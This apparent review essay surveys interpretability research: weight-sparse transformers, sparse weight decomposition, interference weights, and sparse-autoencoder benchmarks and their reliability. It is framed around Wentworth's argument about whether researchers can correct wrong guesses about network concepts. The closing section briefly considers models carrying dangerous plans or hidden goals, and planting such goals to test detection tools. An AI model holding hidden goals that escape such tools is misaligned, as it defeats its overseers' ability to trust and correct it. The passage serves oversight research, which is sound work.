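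Weight sparsity fails this criterion, since sparse models do worse than dense ones of the same size. But a constraint can fail the criterion and still fit the ontology perfectly well. In the earlier example of a network that stores three features in two neurons, requiring a separate neuron for each feature would force the network to drop one or grow. The features would still be right, and the constraint would only have removed a compact way to store them. Gao and colleagues think a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, which would make some loss of performance unavoidable. The inefficiency on hardware is even less informative, because scattered weights would be slow to multiply even if they matched the structure of Python exactly.

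Better performance doesn't guarantee better concepts. Training the sparse models on more text improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights also helps nearly automatically, because the wider network can express everything the narrower one can, and more. A fairer test would fix both the width and the number of nonzero weights, and compare different patterns of sparsity. If networks with one pattern consistently made better predictions, that pattern would probably reflect something real about the data, although people might still be unable to interpret it.

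### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

If sparse networks remain inefficient, much of their value will depend on what researchers can learn from them about dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the inefficiency by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

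Gao and colleagues attempt the second with bridges, which translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. The training objective rewards both accurate translations and good predictions from hybrids, in which one model runs up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers.

To test this, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed it from its value for a double mark to its value for a single one, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. When they did the same with a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, the dense model's output shifted less.

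The bridge found directions that affect the dense model's output. We can't conclude that the dense model normally represents quotation marks this way, because an edit can work through a route the network doesn't otherwise use. Training also pushed the sparse model to match this particular dense model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of convergence. Gao and colleagues also point out that each bridge is a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's activations as its hidden layer. If the sparsity constraint encourages the sparse model to blend two concepts, the directions found through the bridge could blend them too.

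Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, do without a second model. They replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K$$

$K$ limits the total number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ combined. Between the two matrices is a new set of units, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough to find a good pair, while the comparison methods needed about a million.

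The approach worked on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The errors accumulated and gave a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the remaining nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used less than 1% as much text, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on.

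They also compared circuits in the two models. On two of the four tasks, removing the circuit they found in the sparse-trained model barely hurt its performance, or even improved it, so the method had apparently missed what the model was using. But this model was only about 68% sparse and had no constraint on its activations, so it is weak evidence about Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

It is hard to say whether the new units correspond to GPT-2's own concepts. Yan and colleagues looked at six prominent units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit is independent or stands for a single concept. The units also depend on which of two sensible goals the approximation is fitted to. The product stayed closer to $W$ when they fitted the weights alone, but the model made better predictions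 when they fitted the outputs on typical text and allowed few nonzero entries.

These methods rest on the hope that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one. The dense network has too few channels to keep all the connections separate, so they interfere with one another. If researchers could identify and remove the interference, the sparse network would be left.

Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson test this hope on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They rewrite the network as direct connections between input tokens, positions, dictionary-like features and output tokens. Thousands of these tokens, positions and features share 256 residual channels. Writing out each connection separately gives about 331 million *virtual weights*, some of which arise only because the channels are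 shared. For example, a strong virtual weight connects "IN" to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This is an *interference weight*, which makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

To find such weights, they measure how much the loss rises when they remove a weight, which they call its helpfulness. This is expensive to compute, so they also use a cheaper measure of how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

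$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and $p$ gives the tokens' probabilities. A large addition to the score of an implausible token has little effect. If a weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness is about 0.0000045. If it adds only 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 30%, its effectiveness is about 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much.

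Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The resulting network is sparse only relative to the original 331 million virtual weights. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, for a model that started with 2.9 million. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average, but most of those helped very little. An estimated 2.4% of the weights could provide 90% of the total benefit, while keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

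Turner and colleagues doubt that a better measure of importance would help much, because they suspect they have described the network in terms of the wrong units. Suppose a network has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting every pair of tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000. The network computes the same thing either way, but a researcher can see that it is sparse only if they already have the concept of a word ending.

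## Whether a wrong guess can be corrected by trying again

Every design described so far misses something. SAEs blend concepts that occur together, and most of the weights in a weight-sparse transformer still have no reliable description. Sophisticus can accept these failures if researchers learn enough from each one to improve the next design, as the correction premise requires.

### What a failed design reveals

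In the dialogue, Wentworth asks Sophisticus to imagine that he has built his design and that it doesn't match the world's ontology. The result will look like a mess, which gives Sophisticus a single bit of information, that he got it wrong, when he needs many bits about what would have been right. He can patch the design until it looks slightly better, but it has so many details that he will probably end up with a different mess.

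Suppose a design consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to penalize weights as well as activations, and only one of the $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) combinations is right. If every wrong design looks equally messy, Sophisticus can only try designs one at a time, which takes up to about a billion trials. Each failure provides far less than "a single bit" of information. A yes-or-no answer provides a full bit only when both answers were equally likely, and here failure was almost certain. Because a failure rules out only one design in a billion, it provides about a billionth of a bit.

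Now suppose Sophisticus can score each choice separately. He starts with any design, switches one choice at a time, and keeps the switch if the score improves. This takes about 30 trials.

There are cases in between. If the score improves only when a whole group of $g$ choices is right, the search takes at most

$$\frac{30}{g} \times 2^g$$

trials. That is 192 for groups of five and 65,536 for groups of 15, so the cost depends mostly on how many choices have to be right together before anything shows.

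A commenter on *The Plan* makes a similar argument about how networks learn, but admits they haven't worked out the mathematics properly. If a solution has many parts and training can find them a few at a time, the time needed depends mainly on the largest part. But if all the parts have to be in place before the loss improves, training is little better than a random walk. The commenter's example is a network that must learn to predict whether the number of ones in certain positions of a random string is odd, with no indication of which positions matter. A guess with all but one of the right positions predicts no better than chance.

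The dispute is over whether partial correctness can be detected. Even the 30-trial case assumes two things in Sophisticus's favor. The first is that the right option is on his list. If a concept is a curve and every option represents it as a direction, he will only find the best of the wrong designs. The second is that the score favors the right choices. If it rewarded some of the wrong ones, he would reach a wrong design just as quickly.

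### Adding one constraint at a time

A member of the team behind the weight-sparse transformers found Wentworth's dialogue unfairly dismissive and replied to it. He agrees that sparse activations alone don't determine the true ontology, and that beyond some point more sparsity does harm. But he thinks SAE features are closer to the true concepts than neurons are, which would be surprising if a design had to be almost entirely right before it made any progress.

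He thinks sparse connections, a second crude constraint, brought researchers slightly closer again. Circuits that used to need a huge number of tangled SAE features became simple. He plans to keep adding constraints and checking whether each one makes the model nicer or less nice.

He seems right to claim only that the evidence rules out the strongest version of Wentworth's view. In experiments on artificial data, SAEs allowed somewhat too many active entries still learned many of the true features, so a design that is partly wrong can still be useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, provides some evidence from a real model. It tested how well a few dictionary features could identify labeled concepts in Gemma 2 2B, and every SAE did clearly better than a classifier that used the same number of residual channels. This doesn't settle how SAE features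 compare with neurons, since MLP neurons gave circuits as small as those made of SAE features.

The plan also needs a way to tell whether a "nicer" model's concepts are closer to the truth. A smaller circuit is easier to read, but Drori's pruning method also found a neat circuit for a nonsense rule that the network had never learned. If researchers keep whichever constraints improve their scores, they can trust the results only as far as those scores measure closeness to the truth.

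### What the scores reward

Each of the common scores can be high when the concepts are wrong.

| Score | What it measures | How wrong concepts can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at a given sparsity | How accurately a few entries rebuild an activation | Blends of concepts that occur together save entries |
| Circuit size | How few parts can perform a task | Pruning can assemble a circuit that the full network doesn't use |
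| Agreement across seeds | Whether separate runs learn the same entries | The same penalty can produce the same blend in every run |
| Recovery on artificial data | How closely entries match known features | The artificial data may share the design's false assumptions |

Researchers have mostly compared SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could score perfectly on both by having a separate entry for every possible activation, with only one active at a time. Such a dictionary would explain nothing about the network.

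Researchers tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight scores. The original design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, did worse than the others on five of the eight. All six later designs beat it on a test for feature absorption and on three tests of how cleanly researchers could change or remove one concept without affecting others. These results give Sophisticus some initial evidence that repeated attempts lead to progress.

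A steady trend is harder to find among the later designs. BatchTopK, which shares a budget of active entries across a batch of inputs, reconstructed activations best when few entries were active. The *Matryoshka SAE* reconstructed them less well but did best on absorption and several other tests. Its advantage in removing unwanted concepts disappeared on the smaller Pythia 160M. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made features easier to describe, but they also made absorption worse for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues say that combining the scores into one number would require arbitrary weights, so an overall ranking would depend partly on the weights the researcher chose.

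### How one repair works

The Matryoshka SAE is a good test of the correction premise because its design addresses a known problem. It has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with only the earliest entries in its dictionary and then with larger and larger groups. Apart from any sparsity penalty, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ entries.

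In the earlier example, 15% of inputs contain a dog that isn't a poodle and 5% contain a poodle. Suppose the first group contains only the "dog" entry and the second group contains both entries. If the "poodle" entry absorbs "dog", the "dog" entry is inactive for poodles, so the first group reconstructs no part of them. The first group's squared error on poodles is then 2 instead of 1, which adds 0.05 to the average loss. With this added loss, a tiny sparsity penalty is no longer enough to make the wrong dictionary score better.

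The true dictionary still isn't quite the best. The first group has one entry for all dogs, so it can reduce its error by tilting that entry toward "poodle" by an angle $\theta$. If the other entry stays at right angles to it and we ignore the penalty, the total error from both groups is

$$0.30\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is lowest at about 9 degrees. At that angle, both entries have a cosine of about 0.99 with the true directions, compared with 0.71 for the "poodle" entry that absorbed "dog". The repair replaces a large error with a small one, which is the kind of progress Sophisticus expects.

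Testing this at a larger scale requires data with known answers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built an artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form trees, in which a child is active only when its parent is, and some features are much more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, since real SAEs are probably also smaller than the set of features they are meant to find.

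Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovering the features' directions and when each feature was active, even though their reconstruction was poor. Their average F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the information was there, but no SAE design recovered it fully.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with the training settings from its own experiments, and Matryoshka had the worst recovery of the four designs tested. With a budget of 100 active entries, its average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.375, compared with 0.825 for TopK. The earlier comparison didn't include TopK, but both comparisons included BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and their results conflict on whether Matryoshka is better or worse than those two. The comparisons used different training settings and didn't measure recovery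 in exactly the same way. So the ranking of designs can depend on details that researchers usually consider minor, even when they know the true features.

### When the score points the wrong way

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the scores in SAEBench, which he had helped build. He first measured noise by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. One test could detect a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs, but a version of another needed a difference of 0.083, nearly as large as its average score of 0.094.

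He then trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in only one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. The scores also agreed with one another less when the SAEs were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.08 for these four variants and 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs.

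This is a problem for the 30-trial search because each step changes only one detail. Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over several runs, but halving it takes four times as many runs. If the effect of each choice were a quarter of what one run can detect, the search would need about 500 runs instead of 30, which is still far fewer than a billion.

Averaging doesn't help if the score favors the wrong design. SAEBench's *spurious correlation removal* test starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. Researchers delete the dictionary features most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. A dictionary with a clean feature for gender should do well.

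Chanin tried this on artificial data, where he could build a perfect dictionary from the true features. With ten features deleted, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When he deleted 500, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). On a real language model, scores on this version of the test also fell as training went on, as did scores on a related test, *targeted probe perturbation*. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Matryoshka SAEs had done especially well on them in the original SAEBench comparison, so part of the evidence for their progress is now doubtful.

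The best test in the audit was *sparse probing*, which measures how well a few dictionary features can identify a labeled concept. It generally tracked recovery on the artificial data. But on the simplest tasks, when the probe could use 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, while their average cosines with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a bad dictionary, but it does little to distinguish between fairly good ones.

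Reconstruction can also improve while feature recovery gets worse. Among the SAE designs tested in SynthSAEBench, the matching-pursuit SAE, which chooses its entries one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery fell. They suggest that this SAE's more flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between feature directions to improve reconstruction.

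A score should at least be higher for a trained SAE than for one that has learned very little. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that random features did as well as trained ones on automatic descriptions, sparse probing and causal edits. The paper recommends training versions with a frozen encoder or decoder alongside any new design. Comparing against these versions would reveal scores that don't depend much on learning, though it wouldn't show which concepts are right.

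### A mistake that researchers could diagnose

Researchers have had more success with one choice, the number of active entries. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that overlap between dictionary entries, which they treat as a sign that this number is too low, rose sharply below about 200 active entries. Sparse probing performance also peaked near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active entries.

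They also found signs that a budget of 750 was too high for some entries and too low for others. This suggests giving each entry its own threshold, as JumpReLU does, and JumpReLU SAEs did perform much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing when many entries were active. Researchers can use results like these to decide what to change after a design fails.

Wentworth could reply that this feedback depends on answers researchers already have. They built the artificial features, and people chose the labeled concepts. Researchers found even feature absorption through a familiar concept, the first letter of a word. Such feedback can show that a design misses familiar concepts, but it is less useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought of.

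Artificial data have a related limit. In SynthSAEBench, every concept is a direction, which is the case SAEs were designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably argue that a design that fails there is unlikely to work in a real language model. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the assumption that concepts are directions, but that doesn't follow, because both could be wrong. An SAE perfected on this benchmark might still miss any concept that isn't a direction.

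### A language model for DNA

A commenter on Wentworth's dialogue spent several months trying to make a DNA language model easier to interpret. Many of its neurons matched recognizable concepts. The commenter also expected to find one neuron for CRP and one for FNR, two palindromic patterns that are each 22 base pairs long. Instead, the model had groups of neurons that were each active at one position in the patterns. It handled CRP well without a single direction that represented the whole pattern.

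The most useful tool turned out to be a simple map of how similar the activations were to one another. If $x_i$ is the activation at position $i$ in the sequence, the map shows the dot product of every pair:

$$G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$$

The similarity often depended mainly on how far apart the two positions were. This pattern appears on the map as stripes parallel to the diagonal, because pairs the same distance apart have similar values. The commenter doubts that an SAE or any obvious form of sparsity would have made the pattern much clearer.

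The commenter takes this as support for Wentworth. On this view, researchers get useful feedback only if they can look at the structure of activations without assuming what it is. A much more heavily trained protein model produced similar maps, so the pattern probably wasn't a quirk of one small network. But the report is informal, and the commenter judged the results by eye.

The map also assumes that the dot product is the right measure of similarity. It did not show the symmetry between DNA's two strands, in which the sequence on one determines the sequence on the other. The commenter built this symmetry into the final model. A model that learned part of the symmetry without having it built in could represent the two strands with directions at right angles. Their dot product would be zero, so the map would show no connection between them.

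Building in the symmetry between DNA's two strands made the models train far more quickly. But ordinary models learned many features that responded in the same way to both strands, and the constrained models never seemed to learn any. The constraint may have changed which concepts the model used, even though it is true of DNA.

Sophisticus could also find some encouragement in the commenter's experience. The commenter found the most interpretable version of the model's neurons through months of trial and error, and it was good enough for its intended use of helping biologists annotate poorly studied species.

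### Two other sources of evidence

Wentworth thinks trial and error in engineering usually works well only after theory has narrowed the search. In *The Plan*, he describes two ways to learn more about natural ontologies before designing anything.

One approach is to start with physical systems, as in the gas example, and look for the properties that make some abstractions much more useful than others. Researchers can then test the mathematics on many ordinary systems. If the theory implies that a certain variable should summarize a circuit or a gas, they can check whether it does without first having to interpret a neural network.

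The next problem Wentworth lists is why technical diagrams so often consist of boxes connected by lines. If high-level descriptions of the world naturally take this form, a proof of that would greatly help designers decide what to look for in a network. But one commenter suggests that these diagrams are common because people can't keep track of many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because the diagram would need a huge number of arrows. If so, textbook diagrams are a biased sample and may reflect human limits more than the structure of the world.

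The other approach starts with networks. Researchers would train several architectures on images or video of real physical systems and look for regularities in how training stores patterns from the data. Ideally, they would learn how a network stores a pattern without first knowing which patterns it has stored. They could then use that knowledge to find unfamiliar concepts, including ones that no test set contains.

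A law about how networks store patterns would give researchers much richer feedback than a score does, because it could rule out many designs before anyone built them. But studying how networks store patterns already requires some interpretability, so a bad interpretability tool could lead researchers to a false law. Wentworth says this area is much less developed than the work on physical systems. One of the mathematical tools he mentions has sparse activations among its approximate solutions, so theory might eventually support a version of Sophisticus's guess.

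Another commenter thinks Wentworth moves too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and would rather study many particular concepts in detail first. This disagreement resembles the one with Sophisticus, because a general theory can also be a guess that looks right in the cases that inspired it, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

### How near is near enough

How much correction a design needs depends on what people use it for. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective when researchers already know which concept they want.

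For example, a researcher might ask which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. An SAE can supply a long list of candidates, such as surprise or economic inequality, and the researcher can test each one on new headlines. Testing a blended or meaningless feature wastes some time, but it needn't lead to a false conclusion, and one good discovery can justify the effort. It also matters little whether the network itself uses the concept, since the question is about headlines.

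SAEs face a higher standard when detecting a known concept, because there are good alternatives. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison on 113 classification tasks where classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the network's activations. This makes sense, since an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. Prompting and fine-tuning did better than SAEs at making a model talk about a chosen concept.

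Even a correct concept can help with one task and hinder another. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a search system that works better when researchers remove information about a text's language, because relevant documents may be in several languages. But controlling which language a model writes in requires that information.

People who want to explain what a network computes need the features it actually uses. The standard rises further for assurance, when someone wants to show that a network has no dangerous plan or hidden goal. Here the main risk is a missing concept. Suppose ten concepts matter for safety, and a tool finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is

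$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If misses were independent, a tool would need a 99.9% chance of finding each of the ten concepts to have a 99% chance of finding them all. A less reliable tool could still be excellent for discovery, where finding nine of the ten would be a great success. In practice the misses probably wouldn't be independent, because a tool that can't represent curved concepts might miss all of them. Running it again wouldn't help, and neither would using a second tool with the same limitation.

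Researchers also cannot easily measure the probability that a tool will miss a concept, because they have no complete list of a real network's concepts. They could train a network to have a hidden goal and see whether a tool finds it, but success would show only that the tool can find goals like the ones they thought to plant.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of deploying a model, he would for now rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He is still optimistic about interpretability. He would use it to strengthen those tests and invest in it for the future, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.
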